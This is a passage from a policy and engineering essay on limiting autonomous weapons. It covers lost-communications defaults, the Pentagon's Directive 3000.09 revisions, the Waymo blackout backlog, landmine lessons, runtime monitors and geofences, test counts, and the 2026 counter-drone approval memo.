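The main drawback of tighter limits is that an enemy may learn them and exploit them. If a gun ignores slow drones when its link to the operator is jammed, the enemy can jam the link and then send slow drones. The defenders can keep the fallback settings secret and change them, or cover the gap with a different weapon, but they will still be weaker against some attacks.

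At many bases, a better solution is to have someone on site operate the gun from a local console. A gun that doesn't fire because it has no operator endangers people only where there are people to defend, and one of them can usually take the console. This is harder to arrange when the weapon is located away from the base it defends, or when an attack leaves even a local operator no time to respond.

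For a border gun that targets people, holding fire is almost always better than firing by default, because guards will usually have time to arrive or restore the link before someone on foot comes within range. If a base faces a mass assault, its commander should send soldiers to operate the guns rather than let the guns fire without an operator.

### The clause that disappeared

From 2012 to 2023, American policy had an explicit rule for lost communications links. The rule, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as an armed drone whose operator selects the targets. During "degraded or lost communications", the weapon was not allowed to "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected.

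In effect, the rule allowed a drone to finish approved engagements but not to find new targets. It did not apply to weapons that the directive classed as autonomous, so it set no default for a supervised gun that had been choosing its own targets before the link failed.

The 2023 directive has no lost-communications clause. The nearest passage requires weapons to complete engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions that are consistent with what their commander and operator intend. A system that can't do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". If the link is down, such a system can't obtain that input and must terminate the engagement.

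But a lost link does not by itself trigger this requirement. A gun that is still within its area and time limit may be able to finish the engagement as intended without contacting anyone. The passage also does not cover whether the gun may begin another engagement afterwards.

The deletion changed less than it might seem. The 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A mode in which a drone chose new targets after losing its link would therefore be autonomous, and the drone would generally need senior review. Officials could also have approved an exception under the 2012 text, which sent weapons outside its standard categories to the same kind of review. Still, an engineer now has to work out from definitions what one sentence used to state directly. The Pentagon would lose nothing by restoring the sentence, and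 extending it to autonomous weapons would close the larger gap.

The Pentagon has a reason not to require weapons to hold fire whenever no operator is available. In its 2023 definition of failure, it states that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023) replied that never engaging may be the right choice for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The Pentagon's position is persuasive for a gun that intercepts mortar shells over a barracks, but Human Rights Watch has the better argument when a gun targets people, especially if nobody can contact it.

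The wording may change again. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and have it reviewed annually. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### Overload in San Francisco

A driverless car that loses its supervisor can usually pull over, which gives it an advantage over a weapon. But on 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis began stopping where they were. According to Fortune (2025), some switched on their hazard lights and did not cross intersections. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around the cars.

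Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before going ahead. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage caused a spike in requests. According to the company's statement, as quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the spike created a backlog that delayed some answers.

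A simple model shows how a backlog like this can immobilise a fleet. Suppose 300 cars are on the road and the staff can answer five requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request once every two hours, so the staff receive 2.5 requests a minute and can keep up. During a blackout, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, the staff would receive 15 requests a minute, three times what they can answer.

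The fleet would settle with 100 cars moving and 200 waiting. The 100 moving cars would make five requests a minute, as many as the staff could handle, and each stopped car would wait about 40 minutes.

| Change | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 40 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 200 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 200 | 100 | 20 minutes |

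These numbers are invented, but any operator who supervises many machines has this problem. The company can staff for the average day because cars normally need help at different times, but a blackout, a storm or a missile attack makes them all need help at once.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) instead presented the stalled cars as a warning of what happens when robotaxis lose contact with remote humans. The outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Both problems may have occurred, but they need different remedies, because more staff would shorten a backlog of requests but wouldn't help a car that can't send one.

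Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Waymo had an interest in emphasising the scale of the emergency. Its explanation could be true of the city as a whole, but it doesn't excuse a car that stops in the middle of a junction. The figure of 7,000 counts only successes, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

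Stopping is also more dangerous when many machines do it together. One stalled car is a nuisance, but Axios warned that hundreds could become an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately can't easily identify the one blocking the rest.

As the blackout continued, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so it could return the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Pulling over was a better default than stopping on the spot because it moved the cars out of the way before shutting them down. The maneuver still depended on an order from the company, and a car without a network connection would need the same instruction stored on board.

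Waymo's other remedy was a software update to make the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". The cars would send operators fewer requests, so software would make more of the decisions. This is reasonable at a traffic light that has lost power, where the rule is familiar and a car can creep forward, check again and brake. Armed forces have a similar incentive to relieve overloaded crews by letting weapons fire without human approval. But a crew can't undo an interceptor strike, and the tracks that get the least human attention may include a friendly aircraft.

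For a weapon, a better response to overload is to reduce the number of tracks that need a decision by applying tighter limits that the commander set before the attack. The computer can measure overload, for example by counting requests that have gone unanswered for more than a few seconds, and apply those limits automatically. Without such a measure, the weapon cannot detect that nobody is checking most of its tracks, because the operator is still present and the link still works.

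### What landmines teach about unattended weapons

Armies have far more experience leaving mines unattended than guns. Once the soldiers who laid a minefield have gone, nobody approves or vetoes an explosion, and the mines' default state never changes. Only limits set beforehand, or people who come back, can protect civilians.

Fences and signs have a poor record of protecting civilians from mines, and they need people to maintain them. Posts rot, signs fade, and people may take the wire for building material. If the army that laid the mines retreats or disbands, there may be nobody left nearby who knows where the mines are. A fenced minefield is therefore a bounded deployment only as long as somebody maintains the boundary.

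As early as 1907, governments required automatic sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. Lost-link rules serve the same purpose for systems connected to their operators by radio.

Engineers can limit how long a mine stays active in two ways. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time, while a self-deactivating mine stops working when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs down. Using both methods is safer than using either alone, because a drained battery can disable a mine whose self-destruct device has failed.

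Suppose an army lays 10,000 mines and the self-destruct device fails in 5% of them, leaving 500. If the batteries have run down in 98% of those by the end of the year, only 10 can still explode. A farmer can't tell those 10 from the other 490, so the field remains unusable until a clearance team has found all 500.

The calculation also assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. If one factory batch of 200 mines has both faults, about 210 mines stay live instead of 10. Designers should therefore make the backup as different as possible from the main mechanism and test the two together, in the heat, cold and mud where soldiers will leave the mines.

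The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans mines that a person sets off, however soon they would expire. It limits the type of target rather than how long a mine stays active, which has the advantage of not depending on a battery to run down on schedule.

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that some European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty over Russian threats. A mine works around the clock without a crew or a radio link that an enemy could jam, and a country that expects an invasion may think this is worth the danger to its own people. But for the same reasons, the mine stays dangerous after the attack is over. The withdrawals suggest that states may abandon limits on unattended weapons when they feel most threatened, which is also when they are most likely to use them.

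Directive 3000.09 excludes mines in both its 2012 and 2023 versions, so its requirement to keep engagements within limits of time and area does not apply to them. A policy on autonomous weapons could reasonably leave mines to separate rules, but its drafters would still do well to learn from them, since a sensor-fired gun abandoned by its crew raises many of the same problems as a mine.

The gun, like a mine, acts on whatever enters its zone after the people who placed it have left. A fence around the gun decays as one around a minefield does, and the army has to record the gun's location so that someone can remove it later. Safe shutdown also can't depend on a radio message, because the link may fail before anyone sends the order.

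An autonomous gun is easier to find than a buried mine and needs much more power. If its batteries last two days and it has no other source of electricity, it will stop within two days. A mechanical mine needs no electricity and works the same with or without contact with its owners. Engineers can design a gun to block the trigger when it loses power or permission, and to record what it fires at. A crew that regains contact can switch the gun off without walking through its zone.

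Other differences make the gun worse. A mine that harms people within 5 metres threatens about 79 m² of ground, while a gun covering a 90-degree sector out to 1.5 km threatens 1.77 km², about as much as 22,500 such mines. The gun can also fire until it runs out of ammunition, whereas a mine explodes once. A mine's trigger is crude but simple, so its users know roughly what will set it off. A gun with a learned classifier might distinguish a soldier from a cow and still misclassify people in snow. A software error could also affect every gun of that model at once.

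### Deciding before leaving

A commander can safely make a decision in advance if the facts behind it will stay the same until the weapon fires, or if the weapon can reliably detect that they have changed. Under this rule, the commander can decide before leaving where the weapon stands, which arc it covers, how fast an object must be moving before the weapon may fire at it, how many shots it may fire and when its permission to fire ends. The commander can also choose the default state, how many missed signals trigger it and who may restart the weapon.

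After a weapon stops, its operator should use current information to decide whether to restart it. If the weapon automatically returns to normal fire when the link returns, it may start shooting before the operator has learned what happened during the gap. A safer weapon would restore the operator's view first and wait for a deliberate order to resume firing.

Whether a person is surrendering, or whether a truck is carrying civilians, can change in seconds, and sensors can't reliably detect the change. When civilians can move into the area, the same is true of whether an attack would be proportionate. A commander can't deal with such cases by writing more instructions. If they are likely to arise, someone has to be available to judge them, or the weapon must not be able to attack those targets while nobody is there.

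A cut-off weapon may also not receive word that the fighting has ended. Suppose a commander sets a gun to stop at one o'clock and leaves at noon, and a ceasefire begins at half past twelve while the link is down. The gun can still fire for the next half hour. If it can engage only shells falling towards the base, the ceasefire makes little difference, because a shell fired in breach of it is just as dangerous. If it can engage people, it may kill a soldier who has put down his rifle and is walking home.

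## Enforcing and testing the limits

A gun set to stop at one o'clock will stop only if its timer works and nobody has changed the setting. Every limit depends on some mechanism or person, and some of these are far more reliable than others. One way to compare limits is to list what would have to fail before the weapon could break each one.

### From mechanical stops to written orders

The table runs from the strongest means of enforcement to the weakest.

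| Means | What must fail | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical stop | A metal part breaks, or someone removes it | The direction the gun can point |
| Limited ammunition or fuel | Someone loads more than the limit | Number of shots; distance and time in the air |
| Hard-wired firing interlock | A switch sticks in the "fire" position, or someone bypasses it | Direction, time, whether a crew member has turned a key |
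| Independent software monitor | The main software requests something forbidden, and the monitor or its sensors fail at the same moment | Anything a sensor can measure |
| Setting in the main software | One bug, one intrusion or one wrong entry | Anything the software can compute |
| Written order | One person forgets, misreads or disobeys it | Anything a person can judge |

A mechanical stop is a block of metal that keeps a turret from turning past its arc, regardless of any software error. A small magazine limits how long a gun can fire at the wrong target, though it doesn't prevent the gun from selecting one. At 50 rounds a second, the rate of the gun that hit the A-6, 200 rounds last four seconds, which also limits how long the gun can fire in a real attack.

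*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an interlock as a pair of states that can't occur together, such as a lift moving and its doors being open. A gun's interlock could be a circuit that carries the firing signal only while the barrel is inside its permitted arc. If a wire breaks, the gun can't fire. But it could fire outside the arc if a switch sticks closed, or if a technician bypasses the circuit for a repair and forgets to restore it.

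The stronger means are also less flexible. A steel block can't be adjusted for a returning jet, whereas a written order can include an exception for a surrendering soldier. Commanders therefore need to combine several means and reserve the strongest for facts that won't change during the deployment, such as the direction of the nearest town.

Even a mechanical stop depends on the crew aligning the mount correctly, because it limits the gun only relative to that mount. If the crew parks the trailer 10 degrees off its planned heading, the whole arc turns with it, and at 1.5 km the arc's edge is about 260 m from where the commander drew it.

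### How a runtime monitor works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS is a runtime monitor, a simple, separate mechanism that overrides the main controller when a limit is about to be broken. Here the main controller was the pilot. Engineers didn't have to program the system to recognise that the pilot was unconscious, because it only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

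The standard design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. It combines a main controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. The monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system inside the limit from that state.
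4. If it could, a switch lets the proposed action through unchanged.
5. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the backup.

The design depends on the third step. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor that checked only whether the car had hit the wall would always act too late.

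Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly between the main controller and the backup. A latched monitor instead keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a reset by a human. A latch suits a weapon better, because whatever caused the first forbidden request may well cause another.

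The standards body ASTM published a version of this design for uncrewed aircraft as standard F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of the revision, which some of them helped to write. The draft calls the main controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function", and adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor uses it. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job would normally require.

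The standard's most useful idea for weapons is coverage. Every condition in which the complex function operates must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation under that condition. The monitor's abilities therefore limit the size of the operating envelope.

For a gun, the recovery function can simply be to hold fire.

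### The barrier condition

A Simplex monitor leaves the main controller alone until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a more gradual method, which restricts the controller more tightly as it approaches the limit. Let h(x) be the safety margin when the system is in state x. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller must always keep

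dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. (The general version allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.)

Suppose a patrol vehicle with a top speed of 20 m/s is driving straight towards the edge of its zone. Its margin h is the distance to the edge, and dh/dt is minus its speed, so the condition becomes

speed ≤ α × distance

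The table shows the result for α = 0.2 per second. The last column gives √(2 × 5 × distance), the highest speed from which the vehicle could still stop in time at its maximum braking of 5 m/s².

| Distance to the edge | Speed the barrier condition allows | Speed from which full braking still works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20 m/s | 31.6 m/s |
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 22.4 m/s |
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
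| 1 m | 0.2 m/s | 3.2 m/s |

If the main controller requests 8 m/s at a distance of 50 m, the filter allows it. If the controller requests 15 m/s at the same distance, the filter lowers the speed to 10 m/s, which is the smallest reduction that satisfies the condition.

The vehicle never reaches the edge, because its permitted speed shrinks as it gets closer. Starting from 100 m and driving as fast as the rule allows, it is 37 m from the edge after 5 seconds, 13.5 m after 10 and 1.8 m after 20. If a skid or a sensor error puts it outside, h becomes negative and −αh positive, so the controller has to drive it back. An older, stricter condition, dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, would also keep the vehicle inside, but the vehicle could then never move closer to the edge.

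The guarantee holds only if the engineer chooses an α small enough that the vehicle can brake as hard as the rule requires. With α at 1 per second, the rule would allow 20 m/s until the vehicle was 20 m from the edge and then require it to brake at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can do. Braking as hard as it could, the vehicle would leave its zone at about 14 m/s.

A Simplex monitor would let the same vehicle drive at full speed until it had just enough room to stop, and then brake hard. The vehicle's stopping distance is 40 m, but the monitor, like a factory light curtain, also has to allow for delay and position error. A half-second delay adds 10 m and a 5 m position error adds another 5 m, so the monitor has to act when the vehicle is 55 m away.

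A turret could follow the same kind of rule as its barrel nears the edge of its arc. But no controller can slow down a shell, so a limit on where rounds land has to take effect before the gun fires.

### How monitors fail

According to *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for verifying driverless cars, engineers can rely on a monitor only if they isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. Isolation is easy to get wrong. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The design fails if an operating system crash also stops the safety controller or the decision software.

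Suppose the main software requests a forbidden shot in one attack out of 1,000, and the monitor fails in one out of 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both occur, and the weapon breaks its limit, in one attack out of a million. If a tenth of the main software's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a frozen computer or a bad position fix, the weapon breaks its limit in about one attack out of 10,000, a hundred times as often. This is why a separate monitor ranks so far above a setting in the main software, and why "separate" should mean that the monitor has its own computer and, where possible, its own sensors.

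People switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they gave pilots an off switch. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then treated a rescue as not being a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

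This worked well for pilots, whose own lives the system saves. A monitor on a base-defence gun mostly protects people outside the fence, while the crew bears the risk when it blocks a shot. If the crew has an off switch, they will be strongly tempted to use it under attack, and the limit is then no stronger than a written order. It would be safer to require permission from someone outside the crew before the monitor can be switched off.

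Hobbs and colleagues warn that monitors also add complexity, parts that can fail and openings for hackers, and advise against using one where a simple controller would do. A gun doesn't need software to keep it from pointing at a town if a steel block can do that.

### Geofences

A geofence enforces limits on where a machine can go by comparing its position with a stored map. Fortune (2015) describes how DJI's consumer drones used built-in GPS to check their location against a map of no-fly zones. A geofence works only if it is switched on and both the position and the map are correct.

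If the position can be wrong by 10 m, the software boundary has to sit at least 10 m plus the stopping distance inside the real one. Jamming is worse because it removes the position altogether, so the machine needs a default state that doesn't require one. A false satellite signal can be worse still, because the software computes a wrong position with no sign of a fault. Engineers can catch some of these errors by comparing the position with other sensor readings or by rejecting impossible values, such as a 3 km jump in a drone's position within a second.

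Even with a perfect receiver, a machine will follow the wrong boundary if the coordinates are entered incorrectly. One wrong digit in the second decimal place of a latitude moves a boundary by at least 1.1 km. Someone other than the person who typed the coordinates should check them on a map before activation.

A manufacturer can reduce a limit that exists only in software to a warning, as DJI did with its geofence. In 2015 the company said its drones would by default not enter or take off in sensitive locations, although verified users could unlock some of them. From 13 January 2025, it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", in which the app displays an alert and the pilot decides whether to proceed (DJI, 2025). The old zones had covered airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying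 drones in restricted areas*. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier and extended it to its remaining markets from November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

DJI argues that regulators hold the operator responsible, that they never made geofencing mandatory, and that the European change had produced no evidence of increased risk. It also says the fence was always meant to educate operators, not enforce limits. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement, since blocking takeoff is a form of enforcement. DJI also has an interest in concluding that risk didn't increase. Still, a clear warning is probably enough for most hobbyists, who don't want to fly near an airport.

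Once owners connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update", the software stopped enforcing the limit, and pilots were merely supposed to obey it. Nobody had to alter a drone. An army that buys a weapon with a software boundary should therefore find out who controls the updates.

For anyone defending a site against drones, the change also makes a DJI drone's presence in a no-fly zone weaker evidence of hostile intent. It used to suggest that the owner had unlocked or modified the drone, but now the owner may simply have ignored an alert.

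A geofence can be much stronger if it is built as a runtime monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of low-flying cargo drones in which a separate system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses the boundary, so that it does not continue over a populated area.

A monitor that enforces an operating limit may conflict with other monitors. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. A system that handles the most critical danger first will avoid the ground and may cross the fence. That priority makes sense for a cargo drone, but for an armed drone, crashing in an empty field might be better than flying over a town.

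### Why place is easier to enforce than target type

A monitor can enforce a limit on place by comparing a measured position or angle with a stored boundary. A time limit needs only a clock. To enforce a limit on target type, the monitor would have to detect when the main software had misclassified an object, for example an airliner as a missile. It could do that only by classifying the object independently, which would make it a second classifier with errors of its own.

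Copying the first classifier doesn't help, because the copy makes the same mistakes. Even a different classifier may share many of them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex design to perception in autonomous systems, warns that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in components that learn from data. Using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the number of shared mistakes.

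Suppose a main classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless aircraft, and a second classifier must agree before the weapon can fire. If the second also wrongly flags 1%, independently of the first, the weapon fires at one in 10,000 harmless aircraft. If it instead repeats half of the first classifier's mistakes, because the same aircraft confuse both, the weapon fires at one in 200, which is only half the error rate of the main classifier alone.

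Some parts of a target profile, such as speed, are measurable. A monitor that blocks fire at anything slower than a preset speed would protect hobby drones and fishing boats. But speed doesn't distinguish a fighter jet from an airliner, and no simple measurement shows whether a person is surrendering. Under the coverage rule in F3269, an aircraft developer who lacks a suitable monitor for part of the operating envelope would have to give up that part. If the same rule applied to weapons, a gun that targets people could not fire without human approval until somebody built a monitor that reliably recognised surrendering and wounded people.

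### How many tests are enough

Testing has to cover whatever a monitor can't, including most classification errors. If a weapon has a probability p of firing at a harmless object in any one trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

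If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure, which takes more than eight years at ten a day. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

Commercial aviation's target for the worst failures is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore prefer to verify simple parts thoroughly. An interlock that depends only on the barrel's direction, measured in tenths of a degree, has 3,600 possible inputs, and a test rig can try every one.

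The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers fly the same aircraft past the sensor 30,000 times during one sunny week, the results are weak evidence of how the sensor will perform with other aircraft or in other weather. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but testers learn little from them about anything the simulator's designers left out.

Narrowing the envelope can reduce the testing needed by making a higher failure rate acceptable, although demonstrating any particular rate still takes the same number of trials. Suppose a commander will tolerate at most one wrongful shot in 100 deployments. In the busy coastal airspace described earlier, with 9,990 harmless tracks, the weapon could wrongly fire at no more than about one harmless track in a million, which takes about 3 million trials to demonstrate. In the closed airspace, with 20 harmless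 tracks, it could wrongly fire at up to one in 2,000, which takes 6,000 trials.

A narrower envelope also reduces the number of conditions testers must cover. If a weapon must meet the standard separately in four kinds of weather and against three backgrounds, it needs twelve sets of trials, whereas a gun that operates only in clear weather over water needs one. Testers can skip the other conditions only if something reliable keeps the weapon inside the narrower envelope. A promise that it will fire only at missiles does not reduce testing, because the trials must still establish whether it can recognise missiles.

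### Testing again after a change

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of trials to zero, because the old trials tested a different program. A developer who runs ten trials a day and releases an update every month never gets beyond about 300 trials on any version. Replaying old recordings through the new software can quickly show whether it has lost an ability, but not how it handles situations that nobody recorded.

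A separate monitor removes part of this burden. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists as a benefit that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex function works, so it still holds after an upgrade, as long as the new software can't interfere with the monitor's computer or sensors. But the guarantee covers only the limits that the monitor enforces. If a gun gets a new classifier, the monitor still keeps its fire within the approved arc, but the gun's record of distinguishing missiles from jets applies only to the old software.

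| Change | Evidence that still holds | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier software | Stops, interlocks and separate monitors | False positives and missed threats |
| New camera | The same | Classification, using the new camera's images |
| Same gun at a new site | Tests of the hardware | Heading and arc; classification against the new background and traffic |
| New monitor software | Mechanical stops; classification tests | Every limit the monitor enforces |
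| New ammunition | Classification tests | The hazard area |

Field records can also show that something has changed. The 2017 text reproduced in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) says that repeated use of the recovery function in one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly. If a gun's monitor blocks three shots in a week after blocking none in a year, the gun's owners should investigate, even though every limit held.

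### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

What counts as a significant change now has practical consequences in the United States. On 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov, once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, no armed service may review it again for that use unless a "material change" has made it riskier. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

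The changes in a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November, mostly concern lawyers, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. It also has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

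Much of this is reasonable, because a second review of the same test results adds little information and soldiers may die while they wait for a system that works. Hegseth also directed commanders to weigh the risk of using a system alongside the risk of delay, and under the memo, a delivery succeeds only when operators can use the system lawfully and safely. The memo leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, and the four areas that ExecutiveGov lists do not include the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for most autonomous weapons.

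The weak point is the use of one approval to support another. Officials must use existing documentation, including test results from other services and agencies, to speed up approvals for commanders "facing the same threat". But the rate of false alarms depends on what else is in the sky, which can differ greatly between bases that face the same drones. A detector that performed well at a desert base may mistake gulls and helicopters for drones at a port. Reviewers should therefore treat a move to a new site as a material change for any system that fires at targets its own classifier selects. Mistakes matter much less for a passive sensor that only raises an alarm.

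The paperwork also gives an official who is unsure about the test data a personal reason to approve a request. Anyone who rejects one has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for approvals.

Interim approvals could be the best part of the policy if they reflect how little can be learned from a short test. After 300 trials without a failure, a system might still fire wrongly at up to 1% of harmless objects. With 20 harmless aircraft in the area, that could mean one wrongful shot every five deployments. An interim approval based on that evidence should name the site, expire when the software changes, and require an operator to approve each shot until more results come in.

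## The rules for bounded autonomous weapons and the dispute over them

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a base-defence gun is governed by the general law of armed conflict and any policy its owner has adopted. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bans any kind of autonomous weapon. The directive's exemptions from senior review closely fit weapons like the C-RAM gun and the Patriot battery.

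### Which defences skip senior review

A weapon that needs the review must pass it before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets", a check that the 2012 version lacked. Before fielding, they verify that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that could make it fail.

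In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted an autonomous weapon from this review if a human supervised it, it did not select people as targets, and it provided local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come very fast or in great numbers. The weapon also had to protect a base with people in it, or the crewed ship or vehicle that carried it. A C-RAM gun firing at mortar shells over a barracks meets these conditions.

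The Department of Defense kept and widened that exemption in 2023. The weapon no longer has to be at the base or on the ship it defends, as long as a network connects them. A separate exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Bases with people in them | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else |
| Crewed ships and vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt on board or through a network |
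| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Targets for an exempt gun or missile | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Weapons with both an approval mode and an autonomous mode | No separate rule | Count as autonomous weapons |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Paperwork for an exemption | None specified | A written finding before development and another before fielding |

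The exemptions grew while some of the rules around them became stricter. Under the rule about modes, DODAAM's sentry gun would need senior review in the United States because it can fire by itself, even if no customer uses that mode.

The change from "anything except people" to "materiel" makes less difference than it seems. Fighter jets and patrol boats are materiel, so an exempt weapon may select them under both texts, even with people aboard.

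This matters most for the new exemption. The directive gives no reason for it, but an obvious one is that an uncrewed boat has no crew to fight off an attack, and an enemy could capture it. However, as Scharre noticed, the Pentagon dropped the condition that the attack must be urgent or too large to handle otherwise. It also dropped the word "local". If the exemption is read literally, a gun on an uncrewed patrol boat in a busy strait could skip senior review even if it could attack any small boat that its software classified as a threat. An operator ashore would have to be able to stop it, and its engagement zone would move with the patrol boat through other people's traffic.

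Exempt weapons must still meet the rest of the directive. The services must test them realistically, train their operators and have lawyers review them. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. Without it, a crew could not let a gun exempted as a mortar defence choose targets among people at the fence.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review, and the 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction. The omission probably doesn't loosen the rules seriously, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous weapon, and the waiver clause does not cover that paragraph.

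### Limits on time and area

The 2012 version required weapons to complete engagements in a "timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions" and, if they could not, to stop or obtain an operator's input. The 2023 version added "geographic area" and other constraints. This is an improvement, because a missile can meet a time limit and still strike the wrong place.

But the rule sets no numerical limits. It requires only that the weapon operate as its commander intended, so a commander who intends a launcher to attack vehicles anywhere within 50 km for a month complies with this rule. The rule also applies to engagements, which last seconds for a gun, and does not obviously restrict how long the gun stays on between them.

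The commander's intentions must be lawful, and the directive requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. In practice, the limits on area and duration come from that law and from the rules of engagement. The directive requires engineers to build weapons that can keep to those limits.

### The overdue revision

The White House's June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026. By late November the Pentagon had apparently not published an update. It may have finished one and kept it internal, but the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version.

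The memorandum does not specify what should change, and its aims are in tension. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official who thinks senior review takes too long could cite that passage in favour of more exemptions. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Officials could cite this requirement to argue for restoring the lost-communications clause.

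One of its requirements, which directly affects software limits, is that no company may be able to disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army with such a contract would be in a better position than the owners of DJI drones, whose geofence DJI replaced with a warning when it changed its policy.

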